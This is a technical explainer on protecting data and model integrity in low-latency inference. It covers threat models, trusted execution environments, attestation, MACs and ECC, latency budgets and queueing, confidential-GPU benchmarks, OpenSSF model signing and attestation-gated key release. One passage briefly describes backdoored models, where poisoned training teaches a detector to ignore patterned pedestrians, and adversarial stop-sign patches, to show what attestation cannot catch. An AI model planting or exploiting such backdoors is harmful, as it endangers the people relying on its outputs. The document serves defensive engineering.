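# Using hardware to protect data and model integrity in low-latency machine-learning inference

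## What can be corrupted in an inference pipeline, and what hardware can check

In inference, a program passes new data through a trained machine-learning model and gets back a prediction, a control command or a piece of text. A low-latency system must do this within a fixed time, which may be microseconds for an industrial controller or about a second for the first words of a chatbot's reply. The data passes through several programs, chips and memories, and a change in any of them can change the answer without raising an error. Software can check for such changes, but anyone who controls the operating system also controls that software. Hardware protection moves part of the checking into circuits and keys that the operating system cannot alter.

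A car runs a pedestrian detector on images from its own camera and has tens of milliseconds to decide whether to brake. A hospital sends prompts to a language model on a rented cloud server and wants the reply to start within a second. The car's maker chose every chip in the car but cannot monitor who opens the bonnet. The hospital has never seen the server it rents, and on an ordinary server the cloud company's administrators can read or change almost anything.

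### From input to output

The camera sends image data over a cable, and the hospital's prompt arrives over a network. Anyone who controls the cable or the network can swap the image, edit the prompt or resend an old one, and electrical noise can flip bits without an attacker. The server's operator can also interfere. *VeriLLM* (2025), a proposal for checking inference on other people's machines, lists rewriting prompts for commercial reasons among the changes a provider may make without telling anyone.

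A general-purpose processor then prepares the data by resizing the image and scaling the pixel values, or by splitting the prompt into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works on. A small change here can do as much damage as a change to the model. If the program divides pixel values by 127 when the model was trained on values divided by 255, every value reaches the model about twice as large as it should be, even though the camera and the model file are intact.

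Next the processor loads the weights, the millions or billions of numbers the model learned in training, together with the code that multiplies them by the data. An attacker can swap the weight file for another. A provider can save money by storing the weights at lower precision or pruning some of them, and *VeriLLM* lists both practices. A random fault can also ruin a result by flipping a single bit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the value 0.5 has the exponent field 01111110. Flipping the leading bit of that field turns 0.5 into 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38, which makes almost any sum that includes this weight useless.

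An accelerator, usually a GPU, does the heavy arithmetic under the main processor's control. A driver writes commands and addresses into the accelerator's registers, and page tables record where each piece of data is in memory. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues for the February 2026 NDSS security symposium, reviewed 51 designs for protecting accelerators and described many attacks besides overwriting weights. An attacker can change a buffer pointer so that correct code reads the wrong data. An attacker who controls the driver can run tasks in the wrong order, or drop, repeat or interrupt them. The work can also go to the wrong device, or to software that imitates the device. A language model also keeps a key-value cache in accelerator memory, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, and a corrupted entry there can affect every later token.

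The result travels back through the main processor's memory to the brake controller or the hospital. Anyone who can write to that memory can change the result, and Wang and colleagues add that a person with physical access can replay an outdated one. The hospital would have trouble noticing. Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026) that the client of a hosted model receives only text, and cannot tell which model wrote it, how far the provider reduced the precision of the weights, or whether the answer stopped early.

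### Integrity, freshness, confidentiality and availability

Integrity means that any change to data, weights, code or results, deliberate or accidental, is detected. It can fail on its own, as when a flipped bit changes a weight in the car's detector and makes the answer wrong, even though no secret has leaked, the image is current and the answer arrives on time.

Freshness means that data is the latest valid version. If an attacker records a camera frame of an empty road with its valid signature and replays it ten seconds later, the data is still authentic, but the car does not brake for an obstacle that has since appeared.

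Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data. Someone who copies the hospital's prompts from the link between processor and GPU without altering the traffic breaks only confidentiality. Encryption by itself does not protect integrity, so an attacker can change data without being able to read it. In counter mode, a common way to encrypt memory and links, flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data.

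Availability means that the system answers when needed. The owner of a machine can always switch it off. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, which describes a server design for protected models, acknowledges that an operator can refuse to schedule a workload or terminate it. In a low-latency system, a late answer counts as a missing one, so a check that takes too long can itself make the system unavailable.

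### Who or what causes the trouble

Malicious privileged software is the first concern in a cloud. The operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer) can normally read and write all memory and direct peripherals that access memory on their own. The danger is greater on phones and other small devices whose GPU shares memory with the main processor. Wang and colleagues judge direct tampering harder where the GPU has separate memory. Privileged software can also mount an Iago attack, in which it gives a protected program a false value, such as the wrong address for a page table, and the program then protects the wrong region of memory.

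Another tenant, meaning a customer or program whose task shares the accelerator, has fewer powers. It may observe how the victim's task runs, or reach the victim's memory through an altered page-table mapping.

A person with physical access can attach equipment to the memory chips or to the bus between processor and accelerator and read, change or replay the data passing there. This threat matters most for a car, a phone or a roadside camera, where the attacker may own the device, but a dishonest technician in a data centre could do the same.

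Particle strikes, ageing circuits and unstable voltage cause random hardware faults that flip bits in memory or corrupt a calculation. A simple error-detecting code catches most of these errors because they are random, but an attacker who knows the code can choose changes that pass its check.

### The protective parts

A root of trust is the hardware component from which all other checks start. It usually holds a key that the manufacturer built into the chip and that software cannot read.

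A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that hardware isolates from the machine's other software. The operating system can still decide when the protected program runs, but the processor blocks it from reading or writing the program's memory. A confidential virtual machine applies the same isolation to a whole virtual machine, so a customer can move existing software into it with few changes. A confidential GPU extends the protected area to the accelerator by accepting only authenticated commands and encrypting its links.

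Attestation is a signed hardware statement of which code and configuration a device has loaded. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of software as it starts. A remote verifier sends a random number, which the device signs together with the hashes, using a key that traces back to the root of trust. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved values. In NVIDIA's design, a key server makes this comparison and only then releases the key that decrypts the model. To tie a particular answer to the loaded code, a system also needs a proof of execution, a signed statement that a given function ran to completion and produced a given output.

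A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that reveals any change to data. Sender and receiver share a secret key k. For a block of memory the tag might be

t = MAC_k(address, version number, data).

The reader recomputes the tag and rejects the block if the two tags differ. An attacker without k who guesses an n-bit tag succeeds with probability 2^−n. Including the address in the tag computation prevents the attacker from moving a valid block to another location undetected. Including the version number, a counter that increases with every write, prevents replay. Without it, an old block with its old tag would pass the check. The current counter must be stored where the attacker cannot reset it. For large memories, designers use an integrity tree, a hierarchy of hashes or MACs with its root on the chip.

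Error-correcting code, or ECC, adds extra bits to memory so that hardware can correct or detect a small number of flipped bits. A common arrangement adds 8 bits to every 64, corrects one flipped bit and detects two. ECC uses no secret, so if malicious software writes a false weight, the memory controller computes valid ECC bits for it. A MAC detects that change but can only reject the block, not repair it, so a machine that must keep running needs both.

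The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software that must be correct for the protection to hold. Designers disagree about how much to put in it. Of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues examined, 23 place the accelerator's driver inside the TEE, 19 use a TEE but leave the driver outside, and 9 use no TEE on the main processor. Putting the driver inside the TEE isolates it from the operating system, which protects the order of tasks and the layout of memory, but it also adds a large body of code to the TCB, where one bug can undo the protection. The argument for leaving the driver outside is that it can allocate memory for encrypted data without reading the contents.

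The table sets these parts against the sources of trouble. Each cell names the main answer, and a real system combines several.

| Source of trouble | Input and preprocessing | Loading weights and code | Computing in the accelerator | Returning the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious privileged software | MAC or signature from the sender; preprocessing inside a TEE or confidential virtual machine | Attestation before the release of keys; hash of the weight file | Confidential GPU or other access control in the accelerator | MAC or signature made inside the TEE, with a request number |
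| Another tenant on the same chip | Separate TEE or confidential virtual machine | Separate TEE or confidential virtual machine | Access control in the accelerator | Separate, protected output buffers |
| Person with physical access | MAC and version number on the sensor link | Root of trust and attestation, against a substituted device; MAC on stored weights | Memory encryption with MACs and version numbers | MAC and version number on the link |
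| Random hardware fault | ECC in memory; MAC on the link | ECC in memory; hash of the weights after loading | ECC for flipped bits; separate checks for wrong arithmetic | ECC in memory; MAC on the link |

Existing products and prototypes cover some cells of this table better than others. Wang and colleagues found that many designs lack memory encryption and so cannot resist physical attack, and that most lack some of the support that trustworthy attestation needs. Neither ECC nor a TEE detects random faults during computation. ECC protects stored bits, so if an arithmetic unit multiplies two correct numbers wrongly, the wrong product is stored with valid ECC. A TEE isolates the calculation but does not check its result.

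### Poisoned models and deceptive inputs

An inference computes y = F(W, x), where F is the code, W the weights, x the input and y the output. Hardware can show that the device loaded the approved F and W. With a proof of execution, it can also show that y came from the recorded x. It cannot show that W should have been approved or that x accurately represents the world.

A poisoned model is one whose training somebody manipulated. An attacker might add training images that teach the car's detector to ignore pedestrians who wear a certain pattern, which is known as a backdoor. The maker then adds the hash of the finished weights to the approved list. Attestation succeeds every time the car starts, because the car has loaded the file that the maker approved. The people who control the training data and test the model have to prevent or find backdoors that enter before approval.

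Hardware integrity checks can't detect a deceptive input, because the deception happens before the data reaches the first protected component. If someone sticks a printed patch on a stop sign so that the detector misclassifies it, the camera records the patch correctly and signs the image, the model processes that image correctly, and every MAC matches. The checks also miss ordinary software bugs. NVIDIA says its design verifies which application runs but does not remove the application's own vulnerabilities.

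This gap is a large part of the problem for models on phones and embedded devices. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, which use inputs crafted to mislead a model, but none of the defence papers addressed them. Half of the defence papers dealt with model theft, the subject of only a quarter of the attack papers. The lack of work on defences against adversarial attacks may not hold beyond this selection of papers on on-device inference. An earlier survey discussed in the review names adversarial training, in which developers train the model on such misleading inputs, as a workable defence even on microcontrollers. Adversarial training changes the model, though, and memory checks and attestation cannot replace it.

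### Cryptographic proofs and encrypted computation

A client can use cryptography to check an inference without trusting the server's hardware. The server publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them, and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the answer follows from those weights and the prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else, such as the weights. Solberg built a prover, without the zero-knowledge property, that takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove inference on a 4,096-token sequence with Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The inference itself takes only 1.86 seconds in the same project's serving engine. Checking the proof takes another 19 seconds on one processor core. The server must also run an integer version of the model, which predicts text somewhat less well than the original.

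Anthropic's FlashProve adds the zero-knowledge property and handles a far larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, at 72 to 94 times the GPU cost of ordinary serving, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. That rate is too slow for interactive use because it comes from batches, and Solberg's comparison puts one batch of 24 requests at 223 seconds. Proving is slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured about 104 seconds to prove GPT-2 Small on 16 tokens of context with 32 processor threads. Proving times have fallen quickly from the 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B that *DiFR* (2025) quoted from earlier work, and an auditor can accept a proof that arrives minutes after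 the answer, but a brake controller cannot. Lighter schemes come much closer to a tight time budget by checking less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof of Llama-2-7B, but the client then examines only the values along a path through the network.

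Homomorphic encryption protects confidentiality. The client encrypts the input, the server computes on it without decrypting it, and the client decrypts the result. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) spreads this work over eight GPUs, but still took 4.94 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model, on H100s. With Llama-3-8B on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, it took 21.6 seconds to process a prompt with 128 private tokens, before the model had generated any text. Homomorphic encryption alone does not protect integrity, because a server can apply a different function to the encrypted input and the client will decrypt a well-formed but wrong answer.

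## Setting a latency budget and measuring what protection costs

Hardware checks are far faster than cryptographic proofs, but they still use time that the application may not have. A designer therefore starts with the time allowed for an answer, subtracts the time the unprotected system needs, and sees whether the protection fits in what remains. This subtraction can mislead because response times vary between requests and rise steeply when a machine is busy.

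### Deadlines, percentiles and averages

A hard deadline applies to every result. If a brake controller needs an answer within 50 milliseconds (ms), an answer after 51 ms is a failure, even if all the earlier answers were fast. To guarantee a hard deadline, engineers need an upper bound on how long the task can take, called its worst-case execution time. Timing the system is not enough to find that bound, because the slowest case may never occur during the test.

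A tail-latency target allows a small share of answers to arrive late. With a limit of 1.5 seconds at the 99th percentile, 99 of every 100 requests must finish within 1.5 seconds, and the other one may take any length of time. This matters more when requests are frequent. A camera that delivers 15 frames a second can meet a 99.9th-percentile limit and still produce a late result about every 67 seconds.

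Average latency can hide very slow responses. AMD published the log of a run in MLPerf, a family of standard speed tests for machine-learning systems. Requests took 17.5 seconds on average, with a median of 14.7 seconds, but a tenth took more than 32 seconds and the slowest took 146 seconds. The run still counted as valid because in such tests MLPerf limits the wait for the first token and the interval between later tokens, but not the total time for a reply.

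Rare delays take a lot of testing to find. If one frame in 1,000 is late and delays occur independently, a test of 1,000 frames has a 37% chance of containing no late frame. A test of 3,000 frames, which takes 200 seconds at 15 frames a second, still has a 5% chance. To support a limit of one late frame in a million with 95% confidence, a test needs about 3 million frames with none late, which takes more than two days at the same rate. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025), in *MLPerf Automotive*, describe a driving benchmark that uses the 99.9th percentile because they wanted to capture irregular delays that can affect safety and still let participants finish in about a day instead of weeks. They accept that emergencies on the road impose hard limits, which a percentile cannot guarantee.

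### Budgets for cars, card payments and language models

In *MLPerf Automotive*, a system that detects objects in a single high-resolution image receives 15 frames a second, so it has 67 ms before the next frame arrives. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.9 metres in that time. A system that locates objects in three dimensions from six cameras receives 12 sets of images a second, which leaves 83 ms. These rates come from the recordings in the test data and from what the organisers thought current hardware could achieve, whereas a carmaker would work out a safety deadline from speed and braking distance. All nine entries in the first round came from development systems, which need not meet the functional-safety rules for production vehicles. Shojaei and colleagues expect safety features to reduce speed somewhat, and the results leave out part of that slowdown.

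A bank that scores a card payment for fraud has to finish before it approves the payment. *IBM Telum Processor* (Jacobi and Tzortzatos) describes a bank that wants an answer in less than a millisecond while scoring up to 100,000 transactions a second. Sending the data to a separate fraud-detection system takes 50 to 80 ms, according to *Operationalizing Fraud Prevention on IBM z16* (Katkov, 2022), a report IBM commissioned. Some transactions time out, and banks run fewer than 10% of transactions through the system in real time. The Telum chip avoids this transfer by placing an AI accelerator next to the mainframe's processor cores, and Katkov cites IBM's figure of 1.2 ms for an average request.

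For the next chip, Telum II, IBM (2025) claims a response time of 1 ms and up to 450 billion inferences a day. IBM extrapolated that result from internal tests with a synthetic fraud model and batches of 160 transactions. A payment network's deadline may be longer or shorter than these reported speeds, but they show how much the latency budget depends on where the computation runs. A security check that adds 2 ms would be hard to notice in a path of 50 to 80 ms, but it would triple a response time of 1 ms.

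A language model needs limits on the time to first token and the time per output token, which is the average interval between later tokens. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind MLPerf, set both at the 99th percentile for version 6.0 of its inference tests. For DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, the interactive test allows 1.5 seconds to the first token and 15 ms per output token. The server test allows 2 seconds and 80 ms. The first-token limit can be shorter for smaller models. For Llama 3.1 8B in version 5.1, NVIDIA lists a limit of 0.5 seconds and a speed of 33 tokens a second. These limits are useful reference points, though MLCommons has since moved on to a newer round, which Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* covers.

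The two limits allow very different amounts of added delay. A check that delays the start of a reply by 100 ms uses 7% of the 1.5-second limit, and the delay happens only once. A check that adds 1 ms to every token uses the same share of the 15 ms limit, but it adds one second over a 1,000-token reply.

| Use | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in one image from a car | 67 ms between frames | Benchmark setting, with latency at the 99.9th percentile |
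| Locating objects from six car cameras | 83 ms between sets of images | Benchmark setting, with latency at the 99.9th percentile |
| Fraud scoring on a separate system | 50 to 80 ms | Response times that Katkov reports |
| Fraud scoring on the mainframe's own chip | 1 ms | Extrapolation from IBM's internal tests |
| Interactive Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 s to first token, then about 30 ms per token | Benchmark limits at the 99th percentile |
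| Interactive DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 s to first token, then 15 ms per token | Benchmark limits at the 99th percentile |
| Interactive GPT-OSS 120B | 2 s to first token, then 15 ms per token | Benchmark limits at the 99th percentile |

### What protection adds to each answer

Some delays occur only once, before the first request, while the confidential virtual machine starts, passes attestation, receives its keys and loads the weights. An operator can ignore these delays if the server then runs for a week, but not if new servers start whenever traffic rises, because the first users may have to wait for all four steps.

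Per-inference delays occur with every answer and hardly depend on its size. Examples include the time taken to check the signature on a camera frame and to sign the result.

Per-crossing delays arise each time a command or data passes between protected parts, such as a confidential virtual machine and its GPU. One inference can involve hundreds of crossings, because the processor often sends the GPU its work in small steps. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this delay on NVIDIA's B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds (µs) without protection and 15.7 µs with it, mainly because the command path is encrypted. When they ran a language model on one GPU, protection added 2.28 ms to each decoding step. Each step involved about 185 commands, and multiplying 185 by the extra 12 µs per command gives 2.2 ms, close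 to the measured result. The per-crossing delay varies with the set-up, and it rose to about 31 µs on the same server when all eight GPUs worked as one protected group.

Per-byte overhead grows with the amount of data that the system must encrypt or authenticate. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for large encrypted transfers between processor and GPU. At that speed, an uncompressed colour image of 3840 × 2160 pixels, about 25 MB, takes about 2.5 ms to transfer. A text prompt of a few thousand words is only tens of kilobytes, so the per-byte overhead of sending it is negligible.

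Together these costs give a formula for one request on a running system:

protected latency = base + crossings × cost per crossing + bytes / protected bandwidth + fixed checks + added queueing

The base is the latency without protection. The time per crossing is only the extra time that protection adds. If the base includes data transfer time, the designer should subtract it, because the bytes term counts the whole transfer. Added queueing is the extra time a request waits because protection has slowed the requests ahead of it.

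### A worked example with a 20 ms deadline

A hypothetical vision system has a deadline of 20 ms and a base latency of 14 ms. Each inference makes 40 crossings at 75 µs each, moves 8 MB at 10 GB/s and needs a fixed check that takes 0.5 ms. No other request is waiting.

- Crossings: 40 × 0.075 ms = 3.0 ms
- Transfer: 8 MB / 10 GB/s = 0.8 ms
- Total: 14 + 3.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 18.3 ms

This leaves a margin of 1.7 ms. If the 14 ms is an average, the slowest frames may have no margin left. For example, if one frame in 1,000 takes 17 ms before protection, the added 4.3 ms brings it to 21.3 ms and it misses the deadline.

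Crossings can also increase tail latency. If each crossing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stalling for 2 ms because the operating system interrupts the program, then with 40 crossings per frame, about 0.4% of frames will have at least one stall and finish late. That is four times as many late frames as a 99.9th-percentile target allows.

The transfer term depends on how the program sends its data. In the B200 measurements, encrypted transfers of 64 KB reached only 1.86 GB/s, because each one has a fixed set-up time. If the vision system sent its 8 MB in 64 KB pieces, the transfer would take 4.3 ms instead of 0.8 ms, and the total would be 21.8 ms. The designer should count this set-up time either as crossing time or as lower bandwidth, but not both. The speed for large transfers is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid give 3.5 GB/s for data going to the GPU, which would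 make the total 19.8 ms.

Adding up the 99.9th percentile of every term tends to overestimate the total delay at that percentile if the delays are independent, because a slow calculation then rarely coincides with a slow transfer. They often coincide if one busy processor causes both. The formula is useful for rejecting a design early and for finding its largest source of delay, but the designer then has to measure the whole path from input to output.

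The same delays matter more in faster systems. An industrial control loop that repeats 1,000 times a second has 1 ms to read its sensors, run the model, make its checks and send a command. Even at 12 µs each, 40 crossings would take almost half of that time.

### Why a small slowdown can become a long wait

The worked example had no queue. On a shared server, requests that arrive while others are running may have to wait, so a modest slowdown can cause a much longer delay.

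A simple queueing model shows why. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the server handles one at a time, taking S seconds on average. It is busy for a fraction ρ = λS of the time. If service times vary randomly in the way the standard model assumes (an exponential distribution), a new request finds on average ρ / (1 − ρ) requests ahead of it, counting the one in service. Each takes S seconds, and the new request then needs S seconds of its own:

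average response time = S × ρ / (1 − ρ) + S = S / (1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the response time grows without limit. Suppose a request takes 10 ms without protection and 11 ms with it.

| Requests per second | Average response without protection | Average response with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16.7 ms | 19.6 ms | 18% |
| 80 | 50 ms | 91.7 ms | 83% |
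| 90 | 100 ms | 1,100 ms | 1,000% |
| 95 | 200 ms | The queue grows without end | No limit |

In this model, the 99th-percentile latency is 4.6 times the average, so at 80 requests a second it rises from 230 ms to 422 ms. Real GPU servers process many requests at once and don't follow the formula exactly, but they also reach a point where more requests only lengthen the wait.

### A load test of an H100 under Intel TDX

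Wang, Waqas and Smith looked for that point in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (July 2026). They rented a Google Cloud machine with one H100 GPU and used TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. They tested Mistral-7B v0.1 and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, each with protection on and off.

One test sent requests at a fixed rate, ten a second to Mistral and five a second to Qwen. Protection lengthened the average time to first token by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. These percentages are a poor guide to how much protection slows a single request, because the server was overloaded in both modes, so slowing it also lengthened the queue. The reported token rates imply that, without protection, the server completed only about 1.5 Mistral requests or 1.0 Qwen requests a second. Even then, the average Mistral request waited 280 seconds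 for its first token and needed only about 35 more seconds to finish.

The other test kept a constant number of requests in progress by sending a new one whenever one finished. Wang, Waqas and Smith raised that number step by step and averaged three trials at each level. For Mistral, the number of requests completed per second levelled off in both modes when between 80 and 100 were in progress. At 100, the protected server completed 1.32 requests a second and the unprotected one 1.54.

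With Qwen, protection also lowered the load at which throughput levels off. The protected server reached its maximum of 0.84 requests a second with 32 in progress, while the unprotected server still improved slightly after that, from 0.97 requests a second at 32 to 1.01 at 40. Once throughput levels off, having more requests in progress only adds latency. At 0.84 completions a second, raising the number in progress from 32 to 50 lengthens the average request from about 38 seconds to 60.

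The measured effect of protection on latency therefore depends heavily on the load. With 32 Qwen requests in progress, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without it, a sevenfold difference. At 40 and 50 requests, where both servers were near their limits, the difference was 9.7%. With protection, Mistral produced its first token about a fifth sooner at 32 and 48 requests, but completed fewer requests per second. A single figure for time to first token, reported without the load and throughput, can greatly understate or overstate the slowdown.

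Wang, Waqas and Smith advise operators to start with 15 to 25% more throughput capacity and then test with their own traffic. That range is reasonable for matching an unprotected server's throughput, which takes 20% more capacity for Qwen (1.01 / 0.84), but it may be too little to meet a latency target. Even with protection off, Qwen's median time to first token with 32 requests in progress was almost twice the 1.5 seconds that MLCommons allows DeepSeek-R1 at the 99th percentile. An operator who needs a quick first token has to keep the load well below the point where throughput levels off. The study reports only averages and medians, so it does not establish how far below. It also covers only one type of machine, with Secure Boot (a check on the software that starts the machine) turned off, and does not trace the slowdown to a particular component.

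### How to measure the cost

A fair comparison uses paired runs that differ only in the protection. Asad and Grunseid used one physical server with the same disks, model files and GPUs, and changed only the GPU's confidential mode and the type of virtual machine. Other differences can easily outweigh the effect of the protection. For example, Red Hat cut the 99th-percentile time to first token on one of its servers from 3.4 to 2.1 seconds by tuning the software settings alone. The best settings may also differ between the protected and unprotected modes, so an operator should make a second comparison, with each mode tuned separately, to measure the performance users will experience.

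A designer who has only 1 or 2% to spare needs repeated runs to measure the slowdown from protection. In two of Asad and Grunseid's single passes, the same eight-GPU workload appeared to lose 4.8% and 1.1% of its throughput. They then ran it five times in each mode, with and without protection, in two separate sessions, and comparing the medians gave losses of 3.6% and 2.8%. In a few other single passes, the protected server appeared faster.

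To compare tail latency, the tester has to record the latency of every request and compare the same percentiles with and without protection, along with the number of requests behind them. The difference between the two 99th percentiles shows how far the threshold for the slowest 1% of requests moved, but not how much protection delayed any particular request, because different requests may be slow in each run.

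A load sweep repeats the comparison from light traffic up to saturation. Keeping a fixed number of requests in progress works well for finding maximum throughput, but it can hide queueing delays because a slow server then receives new requests less often. Cameras and users do not slow down in this way, so a test of a latency target should send requests on a schedule that does not depend on the server's responses. Shojaei and colleagues send frames at a fixed rate, and MLCommons uses random arrival times for DeepSeek-R1. The tester should also compare the number of requests sent with the number completed, since a growing gap means the result mostly measures the queue.

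Cold and warm runs need separate measurements. A cold run begins with the machine off and includes start-up, attestation, the release of keys and the loading of weights. A warm run begins after the model has answered enough requests for its speed to settle. Loading 14 GB of weights, about the size of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, would take 1.4 seconds at 10 GB/s or 4 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the start-up of the virtual machine, so their results do not show how long it would take to bring a new protected server into service.

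The usual measuring tools may stop working when protection is on. NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts the GPU's fine-grained event timers, because an attacker could use precise timings to infer secrets, and Asad and Grunseid found that these timers can return negative durations. The mode also disables the tracing that profilers use to time individual GPU operations. Some serving software uses the event timers to choose the fastest version of each operation, so faulty readings can make it choose a slower version and slow the model. Asad and Grunseid timed their runs with ordinary clock time or a separate timer register on the GPU. To see individual commands they had to turn on a debug mode, which adds delay, so they took their speed figures from runs without it.

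Earlier programs can also leave a GPU in a state that distorts later measurements. After one test, a protected GPU showed 100% utilisation while delivering less work and drawing more power. In an early run in this state, the measured overhead of protection was 16% for a workload whose real overhead was 2%. Asad and Grunseid rebooted the machine between runs to avoid the error.

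## Making sure the right model and code are loaded

Before a server answers its first request, its users need evidence that it is running approved code with approved weights. Several programs and chips produce this evidence, each checking the next before handing over control. Nearly all of this checking happens during start-up, so it adds little latency to a warm server but can add seconds or minutes to a cold start.

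### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot begins with code in the chip's read-only memory, which runs when the power comes on. This code checks the signature of the next program, the bootloader, with a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. The bootloader then checks the operating system in the same way. If a signature does not match, the machine stops or starts a recovery program. In the car, the pedestrian detector would then be unavailable, so the maker needs a fallback, such as a second signed copy of the software. An old version with a known bug still has a valid signature, so the chip must also store a minimum version number to reject it.

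Measured boot records which programs started but does not stop any of them. Each program hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a register in protected hardware. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The register's final value depends on every program and the order in which they started. An attacker who has started a modified program cannot restore the approved value without restarting the machine. The modified machine still starts normally, and the modification shows only when a verifier compares the register with the expected value.

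A confidential virtual machine needs its own measurement because the cloud company controls the operating system underneath it. The processor, or firmware signed by the processor's maker, hashes the virtual machine's initial contents at launch. The hospital can then check its virtual machine without trusting the cloud company's software.

### Signing the model files

Boot checks usually cover programs but not the weights, which are much larger and change at different times. The model's publisher can sign the weights separately. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a common format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list once. The signature is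 stored in a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a free tool that supports OMS, checks the signature on the list, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed hashes. If they differ, the command ends with an error, and the deployment script has to stop there. Operators cannot assume that their serving software makes this check. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's serving containers verify checksums automatically but leave the signature check to the operator. A checksum catches a damaged download, but someone who can replace both the file and its checksum can get past it.

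The check also has to come before any program loads the model. Google (2025) warns that attackers can exploit some model file formats to run their own code, so a program that loads the file first and checks it afterwards may already be under the attacker's control.

Signing a list of hashes allows many processor cores to share the checking. SHA-256 needs the result from each block to process the next, so a single core has to hash a 100 GB file from start to finish. If the publisher splits the model into 16 files, 16 cores can hash them at the same time, and the verifier still checks only one short signature. Sigstore can also hash large files in pieces, known as shards. An earlier Sigstore benchmark used 1 GB shards on a machine with 48 virtual processors. The operator can also use the list to find which piece is wrong and download only that piece again.

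An OMS signature covers a model's integrity and the signer's identity. Coalition for Secure AI (2026) distinguishes claims about integrity from claims about how a model was produced and about its properties, such as a test score. OMS's optional section for other details is not yet fully supported. The signature also does not show that the model is the latest version. An attacker could supply last year's detector, which has a genuine signature but also a weakness the maker has since fixed. To prevent this, the operator must specify the expected version or hash as well as the expected signer.

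Adoption has started with the companies that helped to develop the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, before OpenSSF formally introduced OMS. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle among the model hubs that have integrated OMS. In October 2025 the Sigstore package was still labelled "alpha", although it supported company certificates, plain keys and keys in separate security hardware.

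### Attestation and release of the key

The hospital has adapted a language model to its own records, encrypted it and stored it with the cloud company. A key broker, which is a server that the hospital trusts, holds the decryption key and releases it only after these steps:

1. The confidential virtual machine starts, creates a temporary key pair and asks the broker for a challenge.
2. The broker sends a random number that it will accept only once.
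3. The processor signs a report containing this number, the virtual machine's launch hashes and a hash of its new public key. The GPU signs its own report.
4. A verifier follows both signatures back to the manufacturers' certificates, checks that no certificate has been revoked, and confirms that the random number is the one the broker sent.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with its reference values, the list of approved hashes for the firmware, drivers and software.
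6. The broker encrypts the model key with the virtual machine's public key. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

NVIDIA's attestation service can do steps 4 and 5 for the GPU and the processor together. The virtual machine then decrypts the model and checks the publisher's signature. If the publisher signed the unencrypted files, the signature can only be checked after decryption.

A replayed report fails at step 4, and modified software fails at step 5. In both cases the broker withholds the key, so the server cannot read the file. A legitimate server is also refused the key if an administrator updates a driver before adding the new driver's hash to the reference values. A routine update could therefore put every restarted server out of service unless the verifier receives the new values first.

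The launch hashes may also cover less than the operator expects. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system that runs several containers (packaged programs) in one confidential virtual machine. The containers start after launch, so the launch hashes do not cover them, and two containers with different programs would present the same evidence. Without another check, one could obtain the other's key. Confidential AI therefore gave each workload its own identity, and its broker releases the key only if the container's program and start-up arguments match the approved ones.

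Customers may also be unable to verify some of the systems around the GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested groups of NVIDIA B300 GPUs that communicate through shared switches. A customer could verify the virtual machine and each GPU, but not the host program that sets up the switches or the routes it had programmed, so the customer has to trust the cloud company for both.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

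Companies have tended to build their own key-release systems. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a proposed open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for model owners who send their weights to other people's machines. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the standard follows much the same sequence: a single-use challenge, evidence from the processor and, where the owner requires it, from the GPU, and a key that only the approved workload can open. The owner can withdraw access, but in any such scheme, refusing new keys does not by itself stop a server that already holds one.

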